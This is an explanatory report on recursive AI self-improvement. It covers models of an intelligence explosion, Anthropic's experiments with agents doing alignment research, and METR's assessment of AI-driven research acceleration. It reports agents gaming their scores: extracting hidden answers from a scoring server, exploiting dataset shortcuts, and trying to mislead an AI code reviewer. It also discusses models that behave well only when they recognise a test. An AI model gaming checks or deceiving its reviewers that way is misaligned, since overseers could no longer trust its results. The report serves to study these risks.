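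The condition for an explosion is that two returns must both be greater than 1. The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles whenever total research effort doubles. The capability return is the same count for the human ceiling in the table above. A return of exactly 1 means that each doubling of effort buys just enough progress to pay for the next. The formulas are

r_E = g_ν / g_R

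r_C = (k × s × g_h) / ((1 − σ) × g_R).

| Symbol | Meaning | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| g_ν | Yearly growth in efficiency | 0.92 |
| g_R | Yearly growth in research staff | 0.86 |
| g_h | Yearly growth in METR's time horizon | 1.93 |
| s | Share of horizon growth that comes from software | 0.46 |
| k | How quickly long tasks become rare in research work | 1.31 |

The growth rates are logarithmic, so a rate of 0.69 means one doubling a year. The value of k implies that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people.

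These inputs give an efficiency return of 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52, and a capability return of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. Only the capability return exceeded 1 in 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in 7%. The 49% depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, so it is not the probability of an explosion.

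Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from the growth of efficiency. Tadepalli pooled four estimates, which individually would give efficiency returns of 1.36, 1.15, 1.07 and 0.10. The lowest estimate counts only innovations that help models of every size equally. In the model, an explosion therefore seems to depend mainly on how fast AI becomes more efficient to run. By the central estimate, a policy that cut the efficiency return by about 6% would prevent an explosion.

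That conclusion depends on an assumption that removes most of the jaggedness. The model assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer, and it takes the distribution of task lengths from 96 METR tasks that a program can score. But the agents in the shadow evaluations struggled with a particular kind of task, not only with long ones. If 20% of research needs judgment that longer horizons do not bring, AI's share would stop at 80%, and the missing skills would eventually slow progress however cheap AI became. Research effort could still rise up to 62-fold before reaching that ceiling, which might be dangerous enough even without an explosion.

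### How short can a round become?

In Tadepalli's equations, improvement is continuous, and any self-sustaining acceleration would make progress infinite by a finite date. Ord shows that acceleration need not have this result if improvement comes in rounds. He gives a mathematical condition based on the generation time, which is how long one round takes, but no estimates.

If round n takes time T_n and adds ΔA_n to the system's ability, then ability reaches infinity by a finite date only if

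ΣT_n is finite and ΣΔA_n is infinite.

The rounds must therefore shrink towards zero fast enough for their total length to stay finite. If they take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and keep halving, infinitely many fit into 24 months. If they take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, following the pattern 12/n, the total grows without limit, so they can't all finish by any finite date. Any minimum length for a round also rules out infinite growth in a finite time, however much each round adds. Ord considers such a minimum likely, since some steps in improving AI will always take time.

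Progress can still be fast when each round of improvement has a minimum duration. If each round took a month and made the system 50% better, the system would improve about 130-fold in a year. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no explosion, would fit a decade of progress into each year.

His analysis also implies that returns estimated from a few years of data can neither confirm nor rule out explosive growth, which depends on how the loop behaves over its whole future course. A return above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, but the return may change as the easy improvements run out.

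Even a completed intelligence explosion could leave a system with uneven abilities. Because much recent training depends on automatic checks, ability might improve quickly on tasks with checkable answers and level off on those without them. A measure such as efficiency could then rise sharply while research judgment barely improved.

### Why the models disagree

The models disagree mostly because each focuses on one bottleneck and leaves out others. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI has already mastered every research skill, and ask whether a shortage of computing power will limit experiments. In Tadepalli's model, experiments are never in short supply, and people always keep some of the tasks. Ord examines time as a bottleneck. An intelligence explosion would have to overcome all of these limits, so if large experiments are essential, it could fail even when both of Tadepalli's returns exceed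 1.

Some errors could instead make an intelligence explosion seem less likely than it is. An AI much better than people at choosing experiments could learn more from small ones, which would make limited computing power less of a bottleneck. Tadepalli's model counts such superhuman judgment only as greater efficiency at choosing experiments, so it leaves out this way that an explosion might happen.

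*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 working paper by Tom Cunningham and colleagues at the Elasticity Institute, presents a series of simple models of how AI may accelerate AI research (METR, 2026). According to Tadepalli, it also separates capability from efficiency, but it concentrates on measuring overall responses, such as how much progress speeds up when AI improves, instead of deriving them from individual tasks. This requires fewer assumptions but makes less use of historical data. The paper also covers the case in which AI accelerates only narrow skills, and Kirgis and colleagues note its call for more data on where AI falls short of human researchers. Shadow evaluations can supply such data, but two cases are far too few to estimate a model parameter.

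### Friction and slow progress on real work

In *Lossy self-improvement*, the machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert predicts that AI will become central to AI development, but that friction will make progress look more linear than exponential. He expects more of the effort to be repetitive or wasted as companies add agents and computing power.

In the models, λ, the exponent for duplicated effort, can represent this friction. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many agents produce only ten times as much progress. Tadepalli's estimates are based on a period when nearly all researchers were human, and copies of one AI model may duplicate one another's ideas more than people do. If λ were just 7% lower for AI, the central estimate of the efficiency return would fall from 1.07 to just below 1, so the friction Lambert describes could be enough to overturn the result.

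He also makes the stronger prediction that progress will be roughly linear, though he expects even this slower progress to bring socially destabilising changes within a few years. Whether progress is linear depends on the measure, as it does for chess programs. The rapid growth of time horizons does not refute his prediction, because companies have also been adding staff and computing power. Tadepalli's central estimate is that software accounts for less than half of the growth in time horizons.

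Ramez Naam argues that AI's time horizon on real work inside companies is 33 to 41 times shorter than METR's chart implies, and is growing more slowly. In Tadepalli's model, only the growth rate affects whether an explosion happens. A constant gap of that size, a little over five doublings, would delay each stage by just under two years at the growth rate Tadepalli uses, but would not prevent any of them.

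Slower growth in the real horizon would matter more. With the other inputs unchanged, the capability return stays above 1 as long as that horizon doubles at least every 15 months or so. OpenAI's figures suggest that it does. Its agents succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23% of tasks half as long in March, so the task length they could manage at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. These rates are OpenAI's own estimates and cover only one company over a short period. They count against Naam's view that progress on real work is too slow to matter, but his evidence still gives a reason to expect a later start than benchmarks suggest.

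### Does a jagged profile lower the risk of catastrophe?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has claimed that more jagged capabilities lower the chance of catastrophe. The bottleneck calculation supports part of this. Until AI has every essential research skill, people have to take part in each round of self-improvement, which slows the process and gives them regular chances to notice a problem.

The claim assumes that a company will wait for its people to make the decisions. It could instead remove the bottleneck by lowering its standards and letting an AI with poor judgment decide. The agents in the shadow evaluations did not cheat in any significant way, but they drew sweeping conclusions from weak evidence and kept going after repeated warnings. The human graders rejected their papers. If such an agent had chosen the next model's training method, it could have based that choice on a bad conclusion.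 Self-improvement would then continue at nearly full speed despite the missing skill, and each round would be more dangerous than with a system whose capabilities were more even.

Jaggedness can also delay the danger but make it arrive more suddenly. While one skill is missing, companies may keep adding chips and improving everything else. When a new model acquires that skill, the pace of research can jump, as in the rise from 91 to 1,000. An AI that improved evenly would have sped up research in smaller steps, giving people more time to adapt and strengthen oversight.

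The effect also depends on which skills lag. An AI that is weak at engineering cannot do much to improve its successor, but one that is strong at engineering and weak at checking safety can improve it quickly without detecting safety problems.

A catastrophe requires a self-sustaining loop to start and then go badly, so lowering the chance of one does not reduce the overall risk if the chance of the other rises too much. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI with even capabilities has a 40% chance of starting such a loop, and that the loop then has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. The overall risk is 4%. If a jagged AI has only a 10% chance of starting the loop but a 50% chance of catastrophe after that, the overall risk is 5%. Mowshowitz's claim is most plausible for the near future, while people still do the work that AI cannot and companies let them finish it.

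## Using AI to make its successors safe

If one AI system builds the next, safety depends heavily on whether AI gets better at making its successors safe as it gets better at making them more capable. In 2026 Anthropic ran two experiments in which AI agents did alignment research, and in both the agents scored better than human researchers. But Anthropic had picked problems that a computer could score. Much safety research can't be scored this way, and several writers expect AI to be least reliable there.

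### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied a small stand-in for this problem. A weak language model labels the training examples for a stronger one and gets many of them wrong. The aim is to train the strong model so that it performs as well as if the labels had been right. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

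PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak teacher's accuracy, C is the accuracy the strong model reaches with correct labels, and S is the accuracy it reaches with only the weak teacher's help. With hypothetical values of 60% for W and 80% for C, a PGR of 0.23 means S is 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 means S is 79.4%.

The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000.

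The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results on a forum. They did better when each started with a different assigned research direction, because otherwise they soon converged on the same few ideas. One of their methods estimated how likely each of the teacher's labels was to be right, partly by comparing it with the strong model's own guess, and then trained the strong model on the corrected labels. This method achieved a PGR of 0.78.

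The comparison favored the agents. They had many more hours, could start from the researchers' code and were free to invent methods, while the people tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring server without limit, so the test data partly served as practice data.

The agents also cheated, in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. In mathematics, some noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, which made the teacher unnecessary. In coding, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some extracted hidden answers from the server by changing a single prediction, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. When the researchers blocked some tricks, the agents found others. Tests on harder or unfamiliar questions did not expose the mathematics and coding shortcuts, because the new questions had the same patterns. Wen and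 colleagues therefore recommend testing every method on entirely new datasets.

The agents' methods only partly carried over to new settings. The best one from the chat task also worked in mathematics and coding after some retuning. Another worked in mathematics but failed in coding because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse in coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's own training system, it gained half a point, which could be noise. They suspect they elicited the model's preferences poorly, but they also conclude that the agents tend to find ideas that exploit features of the particular data and models they work with.

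### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied alignment failures directly rather than through a stand-in. For each of ten kinds of bad behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train a small open model out of it. They had up to 48 hours, and each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents could not train the model to copy a stronger model's answers.

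Each failure had three to five public benchmarks. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

The overall result was the geometric mean of these shares. For example, shares of 90% and 40% on two benchmarks give √(0.9 × 0.4), or 60%. If the second benchmark had not improved, the result would be zero, so an agent could not succeed by raising one benchmark and ignoring the rest. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

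| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer | 60% |
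| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Models trained with them did better than the untrained model in almost every test with Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to draw out bad behaviour. Using a variety of benchmarks seems to have been essential, since methods that the agents developed against only one benchmark did not generalize.

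For comparison with the agents, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Starting new agents from the human ideas made no clear difference. But the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. They see the results as a reason to let agents find promising methods that people then refine.

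A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. In ten, the agent imitated a benchmark's format in its training data, and in eight, it tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve its code. None of the 39 became a winning method. However, the reviewer and the agents ran the same model, so they may have shared blind spots. Chen and colleagues also say that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

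In the part of the study closest to recursive self-improvement, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet found about 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The result is striking for so little data, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet was optimizing for the same Petri audit that produced the final score.

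Chen and colleagues warn that all these tests are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use. They did not check whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks, and their methods may have harmed abilities they did not measure.

### What the score leaves to people

In both experiments the agents could use a numerical score to tell, usually within hours, whether an idea had worked. Chen and colleagues chose their problems partly for this reason. They consider such work comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark measures whether a fix succeeds, so the result doesn't depend on a fallible person's judgment. The agents did not have to notice that deception is a problem, define it or build a test for it. Wen and colleagues expect designing evaluations to become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

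*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes conceptual research, which asks what alignment means and how to achieve it, from running experiments and from engineering to make a particular system safer. It classes the design of measures as conceptual research. The skills needed for experiments overlap heavily with those needed to make AI more capable, so Cotton-Barratt expects AI to acquire them anyway. Conceptual research is harder to automate because no reliable signal shows whether it is making progress.

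On this account, only some of the skills needed to make a successor safe will improve along with the skills needed to make it more capable. An AI that can run a thousand training experiments to raise a coding score can also run a thousand to lower a deception score, but it may be no better at noticing when that score has stopped measuring deception. Cotton-Barratt adds that developers may be better at reasoning about which training methods produce aligned systems than at measuring how aligned those systems are. If so, optimizing the best available measure could produce a less aligned system than following their best guess about which method to use.

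Good scores could also make self-improvement more likely. A company whose agents have removed ten known failures has less reason to pause before the next round. If AIs hold back from self-improvement only because they cannot yet align a successor, as Salib argues, teaching them to do so removes their reason to hold back.

### Careless work that looks good

Training rewards an AI for doing well on whatever its developers check. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that this tends to produce systems that care about passing the check and little else. If developers ask such a system for a safety plan, it may produce one that looks excellent but is wrong.

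Redwood Research thinks that careless AI labour probably hurts safety more than capabilities. Capabilities researchers can run an experiment and see whether performance goes up on fairly realistic tests, but no comparable experiment shows whether a future system will stay loyal once it can evade its overseers. Careless AI labour could therefore speed up capabilities a great deal while adding little to safety, and a company might enter a period of rapid self-improvement with false confidence in its plans.

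*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) explains why the mistakes may escape notice even if the AI has no bad intentions. Training an AI to please reviewers removes the mistakes they catch and leaves the rest, which may look unlike human mistakes or occur in arguments that people cannot evaluate. Because AI systems share weights, data and training methods, they are also more likely than people to make the same mistakes, so a second AI's approval adds less assurance than a second person's would.

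As an invented example, suppose that one project in five has a serious flaw, whether people or AI did the work, and that reviewers approve every sound project.

| | Human work | AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that reviewers catch | 90% | 50% |
| Approved projects that are flawed | 2.4% | 11% |
| Chance that ten approved projects are all sound | 78% | 31% |

The last row assumes the flaws are independent. A safety case that rests on ten approved AI projects would probably contain a serious flaw, even though the AI made no more mistakes than people did. Bowkis and colleagues add that even correct results can mislead when someone combines them badly, for instance by treating tests that share a blind spot as separate evidence.

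Agents in Anthropic's experiments cheated to raise their scores at the expense of what the scores were meant to measure, which supports the first step of this argument. The shadow evaluations also support it, since agents with weak research judgement wrote complete papers that experts rejected. But those experts did catch the flaws. Chen and colleagues' methods also still worked on a hidden benchmark and in open-ended audits, so optimizing a score can produce methods that work beyond that score.

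Much less evidence supports the comparison between safety and capabilities. Nobody has measured whether careless AI work slows one more than the other, and parts of capabilities research are also hard to check, such as deciding which line of work to pursue for the next year. Researchers could compare the two by giving the same agents safety and capabilities questions whose answers the researchers already know, then counting how many wrong conclusions get past expert reviewers in each field. Similar rates would count against Redwood Research's view, as would evidence that training an AI on checkable work also makes it careful when nobody can check. Bowkis and colleagues name such generalization as one of the two leading hopes, along with scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people supervise work they could not evaluate unaided.

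Redwood Research qualifies the argument in three ways. AI might do poorly on hard-to-check work simply because it got too little practice in training. If safety depends mainly on people having enough time, careless AI could even help by slowing development. The skills needed for safety research may also be the ones that would set off rapid self-improvement, in which case an AI that was better at safety research would also be more dangerous. Redwood's most direct remedy is to reward the right things more accurately, especially late in training and in safety research.

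### Do capabilities generalize further than alignment?

An older dispute concerns what happens when an AI's abilities grow far beyond the level at which anyone tested its goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment. They argue that an AI's false beliefs get corrected in every field because plans based on them fail, but nothing similar corrects a bad goal that the AI pursues successfully. An AI might therefore behave well throughout training, become capable in many new fields at once, and then act on bad goals that training had never distinguished from good ones. Soares calls this a "sharp left turn".

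Beren Millidge claims that it is usually easier to know what people want than to know how to bring it about. Someone with no idea how to make a new plague can still be firmly against making one. An AI could likewise learn human preferences about things that nobody can yet do, and ask people when it was unsure.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who has compared the two positions, thinks much depends on whether an AI can keep learning on its own. Open-ended progress needs new ideas, a way to select the good ones, and a way to build on them. Mathematicians shut in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, because they can judge whether an idea makes sense without an answer key. When he wrote, Byrnes thought public language models did not have all three. Anthropic's agents produced ideas and built on one another's, but they relied mostly on benchmarks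 to select the good ones.

To explain why learning of this kind threatens alignment, Byrnes imagines a designer who made human beings 100,000 years ago and wanted them to pass on their genes. She gave them hunger, pain and a taste for sugar, and saw that these drives led to the right behaviour in Africa at the time. Nobody wanted genetic success for its own sake, but that hardly mattered. Then people invented birth control, soft drinks and video games, and their own discoveries changed what the same drives led them to do.

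Quintin Pope objects that evolution is too different from AI training to support a prediction about AI. Byrnes largely agrees, which is why his story includes a designer, but he thinks Pope overlooks how much people gain from selecting and accumulating ideas as well as passing them on. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace question whether people have really abandoned evolution's goal. Unlike the designer, AI developers can also watch a system as it learns, examine its internal workings and step in. Byrnes accepts that this could make a large difference, but he leans towards pessimism.

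He also thinks plans to hand alignment research over to AI are circular. AI tools might make human researchers, say, 50% more productive. But he thinks a tenfold gain, or replacing the researchers, would require an AI that already learns on its own and in an open-ended way, which is the kind of AI whose alignment is in doubt. Anthropic's results are evidence against this for problems with a good scoring measure, where the agents did most of the researchers' work, but they provide little evidence about research without one.

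Neither experiment settles the wider dispute. The methods kept working on a model 4.7 times larger, which fits Millidge's view, but the experiment did not test a model that had spent months making discoveries. *Your Agent May Misevolve* found that models became less safe as they trained on their own data, which gives some support to the other side. A more direct test would be to take models that agents had aligned, train them heavily on new and difficult work, and repeat the audits.

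### When abilities jump

If each model is 10% more capable than the last, developers get ten chances to discover that an alignment method has stopped working before their systems are about 2.6 times as capable. A single jump to the same level gives them one chance, after they have built the system.

Until developers test the new system, they have to rely on methods they have tried only at the old level of capability. Wen and colleagues' method failed in coding because it depended on an ability that the model turned out to lack, which is a mild example of how this can go wrong. A method can also depend on a weakness. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of a harmful plan works only as long as the model has to write its plans down.

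Automated researchers could shorten the dangerous period. Sonnet 5 needed about 60 hours to repair ten known failures in a model slightly more capable than itself, so a company could repeat the process within days of a jump in capabilities if the new system failed in familiar ways. Chen and colleagues worry about failures that have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Other failures may appear only during work that lasts for days, and each attempt to fix those would take far longer than 30 minutes. They therefore think alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, even if it never stops improving.

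In the Opus 4.8 trial, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more likely to recognise a test. A jump in ability could also make a model more likely to recognise tests, even if the training method did not. The old methods might then seem to transfer perfectly to the new system, because it would behave well whenever it noticed it was being tested.

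## Measuring the feedback loop inside Anthropic

In Anthropic's alignment experiments, researchers picked the problems that agents worked on. It is harder to establish whether AI is also speeding up work on the company's next models, because the necessary data are secret. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine much of the data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, and that AI probably caused most of the increase.

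### Who did the study and what they saw

Anthropic started the process. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company expected progress to keep accelerating and wanted an outside view. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

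METR's evaluators saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staff numbers, measures of algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from their report of about 100 pages without METR's consent. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the report's findings depended on it.

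McCandlish concedes that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argues that an exact account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. Publishing the evidence could make recursive self-improvement more likely elsewhere, while withholding it leaves outsiders less able to judge the danger at Anthropic. Publication would not have settled everything, though. METR warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them.

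Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. The check would have helped show whether safety research was keeping up with the faster pace.

### How large is the acceleration?

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. The central result, quoted in The Indian Express, is that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR, which also draws on the redacted evidence, judges overall that the pace of progress has doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

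The figure of 1.9 depends on how one analyses the scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR's two explanations for that drop, according to Bot Mutiny, are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The figure is the ratio of Anthropic's recent rate to its earlier one, so the earlier period matters as much as the recent one. If the true rate before October 2025 was 25% higher than the scores suggest, 1.9 falls to about 1.5.

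This kind of index also hides the shape of the capability profile. It covers tasks with clear answers, so it would still rise if a model improved quickly on those tasks but barely improved at choosing research questions. A doubling in index points also need not be a doubling in usefulness, just as the speed of progress in chess depends on whether one counts rating points or wins.

#### How much of it is due to AI

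METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thought a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. Reasoning by elimination can overstate AI's share, because the effect of any overlooked cause is attributed to AI. METR also had interviews and surveys, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

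A total speed-up of two is smaller than it seems once other causes are taken out. If v is the new pace, the old pace is 1, and AI supplies 80% of the increase, then AI alone would have raised the pace to

1 + 0.8 × (v − 1).

| Total pace | Pace from AI's contribution alone |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 |
| 2.0 | 1.80 |
| 2.25 | 2.00 |
| 3.0 | 2.60 |

METR's central figures therefore imply that AI alone had not yet doubled the pace. This matters because the question in Anthropic's safety policy is whether AI has caused a doubling. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI, though thezvi notes that the card put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more. Both findings are compatible with METR's report.

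The estimates have grown since then, from at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 card to 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.9 in METR's report. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's because METR included unreleased Anthropic models, so the increase should not be read as the loop speeding up within weeks.

A doubled pace also doesn't prove that the loop is recursive, since good tools can double a research team's speed once without producing any further speedup. METR believes that AI's contribution has been growing, as it would under recursion, but the public version lacks the figures needed to distinguish a growing contribution from a one-time increase.

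### Why Anthropic's own figures differ so much

Anthropic has published several measures of what Claude contributes. *When AI builds itself*, from June, reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. METR has also collected employees' own estimates through interviews and polls.

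| Measure | Value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | Over 80% (May) | Who wrote the code |
| Code merged per engineer | 8 times the 2024 level (second quarter) | Volume of code |
| Research and development led by Claude | 26% (August) | Who leads the work |
| Productivity according to staff | About 12 times (October) | Employees' impressions |
| Growth of AECI scores | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Progress on benchmarks |

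The share of code that Claude writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up Anthropic's work. Claude could write 80% of the code without the company moving any faster if checking that code took engineers as long as writing it themselves.

The volume of code is more informative, though Anthropic itself says that eightfold growth almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion that some colleagues reject, tried to work out what it implies. If each line is as good and as concise as before, he argues, every standard economic model puts the rise in a researcher's output above twofold. One common formula illustrates why:

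research output = (code)^a × (other work)^(1−a)

Here a is the importance of code to output. If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output doubles when a is one third and rises 2.8-fold when a is one half.

The answer changes if other work is a strict bottleneck. A commenter on Kwa's note points out that if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, instant coding would at most double the researcher's output of everything, including useful code. An eightfold rise in code would then mean that much of the new code adds little. Another commenter reports from experience that a team can now test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

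#### Twelve times as productive

Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people answered quickly and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. In a May survey of AI users, METR (2026) had asked separately about speed and value, which can differ widely. An engineer who builds a dashboard in one hour instead of twelve works 12 times faster on that task, but may have gained almost nothing if nobody needed the dashboard.

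The people polled could still have answered honestly. By the bottleneck calculation, speeding up about 55% of the work twelvefold doubles the overall pace if the other 45% takes as long as before. Both figures could therefore be right, and the unevenness of Claude's abilities would explain the difference.

#### What a share of "led" work measures

The 26% figure describes who runs the research and is only loosely related to its speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would speed up by a factor of at most 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35. A doubling therefore has to come largely from Claude helping with work that people lead. Staff interviewed by METR likewise said that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant.

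thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who projects from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by the middle of 2027 and may do nearly all of it by that December. Extrapolating from only the start and end values of the share gives very different dates depending on the curve. Assuming February's share was 1%, a straight line reaches 50% in February 2027 and 90% near the end of that year. An S-shaped curve through the same two points, on which the odds grow at a constant rate, reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% in early 2027. Neither curve accounts for the possibility that the last tasks are the hardest.

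Anthropic acknowledges that using its own models to make the ratings is a further difficulty. A model that cannot identify which of its own solutions work may also miss that a person rescued a project by changing its direction, and so record the project as led by the model. Worse, the error could change from one model to the next, so a rise in the share might partly reflect a rater that credits models more readily. Anthropic could check this by having people rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings, and by having one fixed model re-rate the old projects along with the new.

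### OpenAI's research intern

In September OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. This claim is about ability, so it could be true at a company whose research had hardly sped up, for example because checking the intern's work took as long as doing it.

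People still seem to do a good deal of checking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI put its agents' success rate on such tasks at 35% in October. If the earlier proportion needing intervention still held, the agents completed fewer than 18% of these tasks alone.

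Despite their different names, Anthropic's index and OpenAI's intern therefore both describe AI that can do much of a piece of research under supervision. METR found the same limit at Anthropic, where AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers there described "signs of life" that such contributions could come soon. OpenAI's next target is an AI researcher by March 2028. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so there is no comparable estimate of OpenAI's pace.

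### How a threshold for AI research works

Developers use thresholds to decide when their precautions must become stricter. Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes the original idea as an if-then commitment, in which the company agrees in advance to do Y if X happens. For AI research, Anthropic's threshold is the point at which AI speeds up the company's work enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, according to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development and to have made its models much harder to steal. Reaching the threshold therefore calls for these safeguards but does not by itself stop the research.

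A company can watch for dangerous self-improvement by testing whether a model has the skills to do research, or by measuring the pace of progress. Skill tests give early notice but require a guess about what those skills will lead to. The pace of progress is the effect that matters, but it shows up only afterwards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used both measures to define its highest level of self-improvement, as either a superhuman research agent or progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months. Three months at that speed would equal 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate.

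Anthropic has been running out of tests that can measure its models' research skill. In November 2025, as wunan recorded on LessWrong, the researcher Hjalmar Wijk pointed out that the models were close to the top score on all of the company's AI research tests, and that the company offered very little evidence against an imminent acceleration. Anthropic partly filled the gap with surveys. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small and its questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic also overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, which an uneven capability profile makes likely.

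#### Did Anthropic cross its line?

Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had made research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, judged that the public version understated the acceleration.

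METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The two judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant as an early warning. AI can speed up its own development before any of the resulting models can cause a catastrophe.

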